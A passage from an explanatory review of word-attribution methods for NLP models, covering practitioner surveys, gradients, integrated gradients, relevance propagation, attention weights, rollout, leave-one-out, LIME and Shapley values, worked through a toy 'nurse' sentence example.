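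Widespread use didn't mean that people were satisfied. Eleven of the 15 interviewees said their methods were insufficient for their goals. Respondents to the other survey were more positive, and 76.5% said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

Attribution is much more common among users than at recent conferences, probably in part because research papers tend to be about new methods. In the machine-learning sample, 77% of papers proposed one. A data scientist who runs SHAP on a classifier uses attribution without writing a paper about it, and a researcher who checks a result with a heat map may publish a paper mainly about something else. Conference counts are therefore a poor guide to everyday practice. The surveys are more relevant, but they are too small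 to be conclusive.

### Why highlights became common

Convenience is the best-documented reason. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the 34 users why they had chosen a particular method, 52.9% said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% said it was popular, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research and testing. However, the question was about choosing a method *within* a class, so the answers help explain why someone would pick SHAP over another attribution method, but not why they wanted attribution in the first place. The respondents also include people who used other kinds of explanation.

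Calderon and Reichart provide some evidence on how people choose between kinds of explanation by comparing research fields. In the 2023–24 papers without large language models, LIME and SHAP accounted for 17.5% of papers outside NLP and 6.3% within it, while mechanistic interpretability accounted for 2.5% outside and 10.6% within. They attribute the difference partly to software, since LIME and SHAP have popular packages that people already use for other kinds of data. They also think that people who don't develop models care less about a model's internals and more about how inputs affect outputs.

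Needs also differ between fields. About two thirds of the healthcare papers in their sample explained individual predictions, as highlights do, while three quarters of the neuroscience papers looked for general patterns. A patient or doctor usually wants to know about one decision, whereas a neuroscientist may want to compare a model's representations with brain activity. So highlights may be popular outside NLP both because people want explanations of single cases and because the software is available.

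The software makes highlights easy to produce. Users of *Interpreto* (2025), an open-source library, load a model into an "explainer", compute the scores for a text and plot them. Gradient-based methods need little extra code because deep-learning software can already compute gradients in a single call, as Danilevsky and colleagues point out. Some of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed complained about poorly maintained libraries. But only 11.8% of the users in the other survey had been unable to find an easy off-the-shelf implementation, the least common problem they reported.

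The other proposed reasons are more speculative. One is that words already mean something to people. Madsen and colleagues note that the features of an input are always known and often meaningful. Danilevsky and colleagues suggest that this may explain why attention, a part of the model whose weights are easy to show as scores for words, was so widely used as an explanation. The idea is plausible, especially for short texts such as film reviews. Calderon and Reichart argue that for longer texts, a score for every token can overwhelm the reader. They contrast this with images, where people can take in a highlighted region at a glance. Tokens also aren't always words. *What You Read is What You Classify* demonstrates its method on genetic sequences, where most people would learn nothing from seeing a token highlighted.

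Another proposed reason is versatility. Madsen and colleagues describe the approach as highly adaptable, because almost any prediction from text has input features to score. Some methods don't need access to the model's internals. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) uses a SHAP-based approach to measure the influence of individual words in prompts to closed models, which outsiders can query but not inspect, making mechanistic analysis impossible for them. Highlights are versatile, but there is no direct evidence that this is why people adopted them.

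Highlights may also be common because of how they are displayed. Schuff and colleagues identify a coloured map over the words as the most common presentation, and Danilevsky and colleagues say that such maps became popular because many kinds of users can easily understand them. The survey of 34 users gives this limited support. Only 23.5% had chosen a method for its user-friendly interface, and 44.1% reported difficulty understanding the results or explaining them to end users, so highlights may be easy to show but still hard to interpret.

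Finally, a highlight is relatively easy to test. If the marked words mattered, deleting them should change the prediction. *PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) used this kind of test on a new attribution method. Removing the words that the method ranked as influential reduced the accuracy of text classifiers about as much as removing the words chosen by LIME or SHAP. Such tests produce a number, which helps researchers compare methods. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 56% of the machine-learning papers claimed to test faithfulness in some way.

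Being able to test highlights is probably a less important reason for choosing them outside research. Among the 34 users, only 35.3% had evaluated their explanations with a quantitative metric, and 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. The study also found that 23.5% hadn't checked whether their explanations were correct at all, and most of these users assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

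### Why written explanations gained ground

The rise of language explanations coincided with the spread of large language models. In NLP, the share of interpretability papers that used these models rose from 2.5% in 2022 to 66.7% in 2024. Calderon and Reichart suggest that language explanations benefited because models had become much better at generating text and anyone can ask for an explanation in a prompt. If they are right, written explanations now have the advantage of convenience that SHAP and LIME once had. Asking a chatbot for its reasons is easier than installing a library, which would help explain why language explanations did best outside NLP.

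Written explanations also suit the output of these models, since one explanation can address a long answer as a whole. Calderon and Reichart note that most earlier methods were designed to explain a single decision rather than a sequence of decisions.

The amount of computation needed is another obstacle to using highlights with large models. LIME and SHAP run the model on many altered versions of the same text, and each run of a large model takes a lot of computation. Dhaini and colleagues report that their interviewees found the usual methods infeasible for models of this size. Rahulamathavan and colleagues tried to avoid the repeated runs by training a separate network to predict the scores from the model's own vectors. On four classification tasks, the network's highlights agreed with those of LIME and SHAP more than 92% of the time, while reducing the time needed about a hundredfold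 and the computation about ten-thousandfold. The tests did not include writing long answers.

Some of the growth may come from how Calderon and Reichart defined the category of language explanations, which includes chain-of-thought reasoning. Developers often use this reasoning to get better answers from a model, whether or not anyone reads it as an explanation. A paper about improving it could therefore add to the category's count without offering an alternative to highlights.

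### What highlights still offer

Calderon and Reichart describe written explanations as the de facto way to explain the output of large language models, but they find this rapid adoption concerning because researchers still dispute how reliable the explanations are. A model's explanation of its own answer is also generated text, so it may leave out something that influenced the answer or give a reason that played no part in it.

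Suppose a generative model relied on ratings such as "3 out of 10", like the film-review classifiers described earlier. If asked for its reasons, it could write a convincing paragraph about the acting and never mention the rating. An attribution method has to give every token a number, including those in the rating. The numbers may be wrong, but each is a claim about a specific part of the input, so a sceptical user can delete the rating and see whether the prediction changes. A claim about "the overall tone of the review" is harder to test because it doesn't correspond to particular words.

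Highlights also work for models that can't describe their reasons in sentences, such as BERT classifiers. Dhaini and colleagues argue that these small models are sufficient for many tasks, and that their size makes established explanation methods practical to run. Still, they expect practitioners to rely less on SHAP and LIME in future and to adopt methods designed for large language models.

Highlights assign numbers to words, so researchers can also combine them across many examples, as Eberle and colleagues did with biographies. To combine written explanations, someone would first have to decide which sentences gave the same reason, and the explanations might omit gender even if the model relied on it.

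## How is a word's importance read from inside the model?

Anyone who has a copy of a model can compute a highlight from quantities inside it, usually gradients, the values that each layer computes, or attention weights, without changing the text. Methods based on these quantities measure somewhat different things, and they can give different results even for the three-word toy model of the nurse sentence. In that model, "her" adds 1 point to the score for "nurse", and the hospital words "emergency" and "patient" add a total of 2 points if at least one of them is present.

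### Gradients

To train a neural network, software computes how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss. The same software can compute how a small change in a token's vector would affect the target. For token $i$, with vector $x_i$, this gives the gradient

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient has as many entries as the token's vector, but a highlight needs a single number per token. Researchers usually reduce the gradient to that number in one of two ways.

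The gradient norm $\lVert g_i \rVert$, the length of the gradient, measures how quickly the target would change if the token's vector moved a tiny distance in the direction that affects the target most. Gradient times input, the dot product $g_i \cdot x_i$, measures how the target responds when the vector gets slightly longer or shorter but keeps its direction. It also roughly estimates how much the target would fall if the vector shrank to zero, though the estimate is exact only if the model is linear.

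Suppose that vectors have two entries and that a token's gradient is $(3, -4)$, which has a norm of 5. If the token's vector is $(2, 1)$, the dot product is $6 - 4 = 2$, so the token supports the target. If the vector is $(1, 2)$, the dot product is $3 - 8 = -5$, so the token counts against the target. The norm is 5 in both cases, so it shows that the model is sensitive at this position but not what the word there contributes.

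One argument against gradient times input, which Madsen and colleagues mention, is that the input isn't directly related to the model. A developer could add the same constant to every token's vector and correct for it in the next layer. The predictions and gradients would stay the same, but the dot products would change. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists sensitivity to such shifts among the weaknesses of gradient-based scores.

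In the toy model, each word is a single number that equals 1 when the word is present. The gradients of $s_{\text{nurse}} = h + 2(e + p - ep)$ are

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial e} = 2(1 - p) = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial p} = 2(1 - e) = 0$$

Both versions therefore give "her" a score of 1 and the hospital words 0, although the hospital words together supply 2 of the 3 points. The calculation is correct, because making "emergency" slightly weaker has no effect while "patient" is in the sentence. If "patient" were masked, the gradient for "emergency" would be 2.

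The same problem can occur with a single input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, even though the input is responsible for the entire output. Neural networks contain many flat regions, so a gradient of 0 is weak evidence that a word didn't matter.

### Integrated gradients

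Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced in 2017, deals with flat regions by measuring the gradient at many points between a baseline $x'$ and the real input $x$. For each entry $i$ of the input, the score is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual text. The integral is the average gradient along the way, and the factor in front is the distance the entry travels. A token's score is the sum of its entries' scores.

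For the toy model, the natural baseline is the sentence with all three words masked. Partway along the line, $h$, $e$ and $p$ all equal $\alpha$. The gradient for "her" is 1 throughout. The gradient for "emergency" is $2(1 - \alpha)$, which falls from 2 to 0 as "patient" is unmasked, so it averages 1. The gradient for "patient" behaves the same way. Each word therefore gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to 3, which equals the difference between the full sentence (3 points) and the masked one (0 points).

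This always happens, for any differentiable model, and the property is called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness fixes the total of the scores but not how it is divided among the words. A path that restored "emergency" first and then "patient" would give them 2 and 0, which have the same total. The straight line has the advantage of treating the two words equally. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that it is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

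Integrated gradients are also proven to be linear, which makes the method suitable for contrasts. In the toy model, the integrated gradients for "doctor" are 0 on "her" and 1 on each hospital word, so subtracting them from the scores for "nurse" leaves credit only on "her".

Software approximates the integral by averaging over a limited number of points. The 2017 paper found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Developers can use completeness to check the approximation. With 20 evenly spaced points, ending at the full sentence, the hospital words in the toy model would get 0.95 each, and the total would be 2.9 instead of 3. Adding more points would bring the total closer to 3.

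The paper also applied the method to a model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they require. Many highlights were sensible, such as "how many" for questions that ask for a number. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the method marked "charles" as a reason to expect a yes-or-no answer. A developer would want to know this, since the name has nothing to do with the type of question.

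### What is the empty version of a sentence?

Every integrated-gradients score is relative to a baseline, which is hard to choose for text. The 2017 paper recommends a vector of zeros for each token. No word has that vector, so the baseline isn't a valid input. But the paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. Other researchers use padding tokens, which software adds to short texts to make all texts in a batch the same length. Zhao and colleagues note that there are still no clear criteria for choosing a baseline.

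Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for using the mask token, rather than padding, as the baseline. The padding vector is untrained, so it might lie close to the vector of a meaningful word. The mask token replaces many different words during training, so ideally its vector is no closer to one word than to another. In Enguehard's experiments, replacing padding with the mask token greatly improved ordinary integrated gradients.

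Even with a good baseline, the points in between are a problem. The vector halfway between the mask token and "her" belongs to no word and is unlike any the model was trained on. Discretized Integrated Gradients addresses this by replacing the straight line with a series of steps through the vectors of real words. Enguehard objects that the ordinary method also changes all the words at once. When every word's vector is partway to the baseline, the sentence may mean something quite different from the original, or nothing at all.

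Sequential Integrated Gradients therefore moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real vector, while the other words stay as they are. Enguehard compared the methods on three models (BERT and two close relatives) and three sets of film reviews. One measure was comprehensiveness, or how much the prediction weakens after masking the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. The sequential method beat ordinary integrated gradients on this measure in seven of the nine combinations. For BERT on one dataset, the sequential method scored 0.39, ordinary integrated gradients 0.35, the discretized method 0.29 and gradient times input 0.09. With the mask token as the baseline, the discretized method generally did worse than the ordinary one, which suggests that passing through real words matters less than the discretized method's inventors thought.

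These gains come at a price that the toy model makes visible. With "patient" held in place, the gradient for "emergency" is 0 along the whole path, so the sequential method gives the hospital words 0 each, just as the plain gradient did. The scores no longer add up to 3 because completeness now holds only for one word at a time:

$$\sum_j \text{SIG}_{ij}(x) = f(x) - f(\text{the sentence with word } i \text{ masked})$$

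The right-hand side is the effect of masking word $i$. Apart from a scaling factor that is the same for every word, the method's word scores are therefore the same as those from masking each word in turn and running the model again. For a 25-word sentence, masking takes 26 runs of the model, while the sequential method with 50 points per word takes 1,250 gradient computations to produce nearly the same ranking. This similarity also makes the method's good results less surprising, since comprehensiveness is itself a masking test.

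Enguehard acknowledges that the method is slow. Explaining 2,000 longer reviews for BERT took about five days on a single graphics processor. Using only 10 points per word makes it faster, and on BERT this still gave better results (0.37) than ordinary integrated gradients with 250 points (0.35) for about the same amount of computation.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the model. It gives the output an amount of "relevance" equal to the target, and each layer passes its relevance to the layer below until it reaches the tokens. The total relevance should be the same in every layer, a principle called conservation. Researchers developed LRP in 2015 to score the pixels of an image. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) describes this history and adapts the method to transformers, the type of network behind BERT and modern chatbots.

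In the simplest case, a neuron adds up weighted inputs. If $z_{ij}$ is what input $i$ contributes to neuron $j$, the input receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon} \, R_j$$

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6 and a value of 3, the sum of contributions of 4 and −1. Its inputs receive $\tfrac{4}{3} \times 6 = 8$ and $-\tfrac{1}{3} \times 6 = -2$, which add up to the original 6. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the scores from becoming very large when positive and negative contributions almost cancel.

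Transformers are harder because of attention. In each layer, a token's position collects information from the other positions as a weighted average,

$$o_j = \sum_i A_{ji} v_i$$

where $v_i$ is a vector computed from token $i$ and the attention weight $A_{ji}$ determines how much of it goes to position $j$. The weights are themselves the result of a computation. The model scores how well each pair of positions matches, then applies a softmax so that the weights for position $j$ add up to 1. The basic LRP rule covers neither the multiplication of $A_{ji}$ by $v_i$ nor the softmax.

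*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and layer normalisation (a step that rescales each vector) as the main reasons simple gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its solution treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance flows through the vectors $v_i$. This is stable, but it ignores a word's effect on the attention weights themselves.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, proposed rules for the missing parts. Where the model multiplies an attention weight by a vector, each factor receives half of the relevance. They approximate the softmax by a straight line near its current input and let a constant term absorb some of the relevance, because part of the softmax's output doesn't come from the matching scores. Even when those scores are all zero, a softmax over $N$ positions gives each one a weight of $1/N$. They count the absorbed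 relevance as preserved, but it doesn't reach the tokens, so the tokens' scores may not add up to the target.

Despite its elaborate rules, the method amounts to gradient times input with a modified gradient, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shows in applying it to forecasting models. It takes about as long as one ordinary gradient computation. Achtibat and colleagues used it on models as large as Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7b and found it more faithful than the alternatives they tested.

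The rules follow the steps of the computation, though, so two models that always give the same output can get different explanations. The toy model again provides an example. Applied to $h + 2(e + p - ep)$, the rules give the four terms 1, 2, 2 and −2, then split the −2 equally between "emergency" and "patient". Every word ends up with 1, as with integrated gradients. But the same function can also be written as

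$$s_{\text{nurse}} = h + 2 - 2(1 - e)(1 - p)$$

When both hospital words are present, the last term is 0, so it passes no relevance to them. "Her" still gets 1, and the constant absorbs 2.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proved that AttnLRP has this weakness and measured it in a small image classifier. It compared two versions of the classifier that had the same weights and computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores. The classifier used simplified attention without a softmax, so the size of the effect in a real transformer is unknown.

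Researchers keep finding parts of the transformer that earlier rules left out. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations skipped the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every position separately. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing versions for transformers also ignore positional encoding, the information about word order, and so violate conservation. This omission could matter for a phrase like "3 out of 10", whose meaning depends on the order of its words.

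### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights are easy to read as a highlight because they are never negative, they add up to 1, and the model has to compute them anyway. Before transformers became standard, text classifiers often had a single attention layer near the output. A recurrent network read the text word by word and produced a vector for each position, and the classifier based its decision on the weighted average of these vectors. The words with the largest weights were not necessarily responsible for the decision, because a word could also influence the output through the recurrent network's memory, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* warned in 2017.

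Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the idea on classification, question answering and inference tasks. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance. They compared how each measure ranked the words, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset and class, and agreement with the effect of deleting each word ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processed each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

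That contrast suggests that the problem lies in the recurrent network, where the vector at the position of "waste" also carries information about the words around it. A large weight on that position therefore isn't necessarily a large weight on the word.

Jain and Wallace also expected different attention weights to lead to different predictions. To test this, they changed only the weights in a trained model. In one negative film review, the model gave "waste" a high weight. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by 0.006. They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. For the same review, they found a set that concentrated on "was", and the output was still 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was a task of detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where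 a few words identify the positive cases and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but objected to the altered weights. The model had learned its attention weights together with its other parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced them by hand, separately for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so with 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, it would be surprising if no other set of weights worked. The existence of a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

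They proposed four tests of their own, using the same kind of recurrent network:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to give every position the same weight. On two news datasets, performance barely changed (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them, where 1 is perfect). Attention can't explain much in a model that does equally well without it, so they dropped these datasets.
- **Repeated training.** They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On short film reviews the attention weights were fairly stable, but for patients without diabetes they varied a great deal, which makes the alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less remarkable there.
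- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the attention weights to a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.40 with equal weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself and 0.75 with weights from the recurrent network.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete model to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. This worked, but the attention weights usually couldn't move as far from the originals as in the earlier experiment without affecting the predictions. When the simpler model borrowed the adversary's weights, its score on the diabetes task fell to 0.50.

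The papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a model can reach the same predictions with quite different attention, and they cautioned anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". They also showed that the learned weights aren't arbitrary. But the borrowed-weights test shows that attention picks out words that are informative for the task, and those words aren't necessarily the reason for this particular model's prediction, so Jain and Wallace's doubts about faithfulness largely stand.

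However, their results may depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not train adversaries to attend to different words in question answering and inference. Both 2019 papers were also mainly about recurrent networks with one layer of attention. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights each, so someone who wants a highlight has to choose among 144 sets.

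### Following attention through the layers

Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), combines the layers instead of choosing among them. It usually starts by averaging the sets of weights within a layer. It then allows for residual connections, which add a position's old vector to the new information that attention brings in. Rollout assumes an even split between old and new:

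$$\hat{A} = 0.5 A + 0.5 I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents each position keeping its own content. Multiplying these matrices across all the layers gives each input token's share of each final vector.

Suppose a model has two layers and two positions, the blank and "her". In both layers, the adjusted weights give the blank 0.7 of its own content and 0.3 of the content at "her", while "her" keeps 0.9 of its own. Information from "her" can move to the blank in the first layer and stay there ($0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$), or remain at its own position in the first layer and move to the blank in the second ($0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$). The rollout score for "her" is the sum, 0.48. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains the method as a sum over all the paths from a token to a position.

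The even split is an assumption. *GlobEnc* (2022) cites measurements showing that tokens tend to preserve their own content much more than they mix with others, so rollout probably exaggerates the mixing. Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward blocks and the content of the vectors that attention moves, so a large weight on a vector counts as a large contribution even if later layers don't use that vector.

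An even more basic limitation for the nurse sentence is that rollout doesn't use the target. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout's scores are the same whichever class the model favours. With BERT, the highlight for "nurse" would be identical to the highlight for "doctor", and a contrast between them would be 0 for every word. The same paper nonetheless regards rollout as closer to how a transformer routes information than gradient-based methods are. Rollout may describe roughly where information went, but it can't show which answer that information supported.

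### How the methods compare on BERT

You et al. tested four of these methods on BERT classifiers for two sets of film reviews, one of short sentences (SST) and one of full reviews (IMDb). They compared each method's scores with the effect of removing each token individually. They also removed tokens in order of importance, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and measured how much better the prediction held up in the first case. A larger difference means the method ranked the tokens better.

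| Method | SST: correlation with single removals | SST: gap | IMDb: correlation with single removals | IMDb: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Relevance propagation (LRP) did best on every measure, and rollout did poorly. The older version of LRP, which treats attention weights as constants, was at least as good as AttnLRP except for the gap on short sentences. You et al. suspect that AttnLRP's softmax rule hurts its results, since dropping the rule helped most in the middle and later layers.

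A method can correlate poorly with single-token removal because it handles redundancy better. In the toy model, removing one token at a time would give both hospital words a score of 0. Single removals are also an imperfect standard because their scores had a gap of only 3.14 on IMDb, less than half that of either version of LRP. Redundancy is a less likely explanation for the low correlations of integrated gradients, because its gaps were also the smallest. A different baseline might have helped, since the choice of baseline mattered so much in Enguehard's experiments.

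Methods also often disagree on models other than BERT. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that researchers should report the baseline, path or propagation rule along with the heat map. They also caution that gradient-based scores aren't causal effects unless further assumptions hold.

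### Access and cost

The last column of this table gives the scores for "her", "emergency" and "patient" in the toy model.

| Method | What it needs | Computation for one target | Toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | gradients | one forward and one backward pass | 1, 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input | gradients and token vectors | one forward and one backward pass | 1, 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | gradients and a baseline | usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | 1, 1, 1 |
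| Sequential Integrated Gradients | gradients and a baseline for each word | number of points × number of words | 1, 0, 0 |
| AttnLRP | a rule for every operation in the model | one forward and roughly one backward pass | 1, 1, 1 or 1, 0, 0 |
| Attention rollout | attention weights from every layer | one forward pass | has no attention |

A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model, and a backward pass computes the gradients. Methods that need only one or two passes take the least computation, but integrated gradients can take more than changing the text does. Masking each word of a 25-word sentence in turn takes fewer runs than integrated gradients with 50 points, and it needs no gradients. For a 2,000-word document, masking takes more runs than integrated gradients, and relevance propagation has a clear advantage because its number of passes doesn't grow with the length of the text.

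Access to the model's internals is often the stricter limit on using these methods. Lyu and colleagues class both gradient-based methods and attention analysis as "white-box", meaning they need that access. A developer can apply them to BERT or any other model with downloadable weights, but someone who can only query a closed model has to change the input text and see how the output changes.

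## How is a word's importance measured by removing it?

The most direct way to measure a word's importance is to remove it, run the model again and see how much the target falls. Methods based on this work without access to the model's internals, but they need the output as a number. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that closed, commercial models typically don't provide all the probabilities that the standard calculation requires.

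### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one token at a time. If $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token $i$, the score is

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. Because they used the correct label rather than the model's prediction, a negative score identified a word that had made the correct label less probable. For example, erasing "bonehead" from the strongly positive "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" improved the prediction.

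"Removing" a word can mean several things. Deleting "her" from the nurse sentence leaves "to see patient" and moves the last word one place to the left. Replacing it with a mask token, a padding token or a vector of zeros keeps the other words in position, and so does blocking the model's attention to it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) also tested substitution, in which a second language model proposes words for the gap and the method averages the original model's predictions over them. This was more than ten times slower than the other options, even with only ten proposals per input.

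Substitution also gives predictable words little credit, because it measures what a word adds beyond what the rest of the sentence already suggests. Suppose the second model proposes "her" 60% of the time and "the" otherwise. In the toy model of the nurse sentence, the score for "nurse" is 3 with "her" and 2 without it, so the average is 2.6 and "her" gets 0.4. With a mask token, "her" would get 1. The other replacements avoid this effect, but they can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training.

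### When another word covers for the missing one

In the toy model, removing one hospital word doesn't change the score while the other remains, so leave-one-out assigns 1 to "her" and 0 to each hospital word, as the plain gradient did. The highlight misses the hospital context entirely, although masking both hospital words lowers the score by 2 points.

This also happens outside the toy model, because documents often repeat themselves. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 145 questions about single pages of long documents, and for 30 of them, the relevant fact appeared more than once. An existing procedure masks each part of a page in turn and keeps only questions for which one part clearly matters most. It kept 68% of the questions without a repeated fact, but only 37% of those with one.

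*Cited but Unused* (2026) used deletion to investigate where a model's claims came from when the model could draw on both supplied passages and its own memory. Leave-one-out, which deletes one source at a time, scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's explanation is that deleting a source, even the one the model actually used, has little effect if the model can get the same claim from another passage or from memory.

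In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) trained a linear model to predict leave-one-out scores from the attention weights of classifiers built from recent language models. They then checked how well the predicted and actual scores identified passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. The two did about equally well when removing a single passage could change the classifier's prediction substantially. In other cases, including documents with duplicate evidence, the predicted scores did better. This doesn't mean they are more faithful, because the test was whether they found evidence relevant to the question, whether or not the classifier had used it. Leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long as predicting the scores, roughly what we'd expect from one extra run per passage, since the documents had about 37 passages on average.

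One way to handle redundancy is to remove several words at once. Li and colleagues trained a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes a classifier's decision. This search can show that two words matter together, but it doesn't measure how much each one contributed.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes many different combinations of words and summarises the results with a linear formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for text, images and other data. For a text, it works as follows:

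1. Make many altered versions of the text, each with a random number of randomly chosen words removed. A vector $z$ of ones and zeros records which words are present.
2. Run the model on every version.
3. Give each version a weight $\pi(z)$ that is larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula to the outputs by choosing the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error:

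$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $D$ is a distance between the two texts, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. The coefficients $w_i$ are the attribution scores. To keep the explanation readable, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only a fixed number of words to have nonzero coefficients.

With three words there are only eight versions, so the toy model needs no sampling. Suppose first that all eight have equal weight. The four versions with "emergency" score 2, 3, 2 and 3, an average of 2.5, and the four without it score 0, 1, 2 and 3, an average of 1.5. The coefficient for "emergency" is the difference, 1. The other two words also get 1, and the intercept $w_0$ is 0.5:

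$$\hat{s}_{\text{nurse}} = 0.5 + h + e + p$$

The hospital words now get credit, but the formula is wrong by half a point for all eight versions. For the full sentence, it predicts 3.5, while the model gives 3. A linear formula can't represent that the second hospital word adds nothing, so fitting it spreads the error across the versions.

The weights determine where the formula should be most accurate. If each masked word cuts a version's weight to a quarter, the coefficient for "her" stays at 1, but each hospital word drops to 0.4 and the intercept rises to 1.28. The prediction for the full sentence is now 3.08, much closer to the true value of 3. For the fully masked sentence it is 1.28, further from the true value of 0. The weighting makes the approximation local, meaning that it describes the model well near the original sentence and less well elsewhere. If versions with two or more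 masked words have almost no weight, the coefficients approach 1, 0 and 0, the same as leave-one-out. The choice of weights can therefore decide whether the hospital words appear in the highlight, though few readers would think to ask about it.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered versions and showing the user the result. In the toy model, this check would reveal the half-point errors.

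LIME can still expose a classifier that is badly flawed despite its high accuracy. In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

For longer texts, sampling adds another source of error. A 25-word sentence has about 33.6 million masked versions, and LIME typically tries at most a few thousand, so a different random sample can produce a different highlight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

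The problem is worse for whole documents. *Focus-LIME* (2026) tested LIME on long legal contracts with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, measuring how much the output changes when the top-ranked words are removed. Standard LIME scored 0 for both models. The paper's method first narrows down the candidate words and then applies LIME only to those, which raised the scores to between 0.47 and 0.54. A cheaper model can do the narrowing with little loss, but explaining the cheaper model instead of the target also scored 0.

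### Shapley values and SHAP

Leave-one-out measures each word's effect when all the others are present. We could instead start with a fully masked sentence and measure the effect of adding each word on its own. In the toy model, this gives "her" 1 and each hospital word 2, for a total of 5, although the full sentence scores only 3. Shapley values avoid both extremes by adding the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging each word's contribution across those orders.

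| Order of adding words | her | emergency | patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| her, emergency, patient | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| her, patient, emergency | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| emergency, her, patient | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| emergency, patient, her | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| patient, her, emergency | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| patient, emergency, her | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

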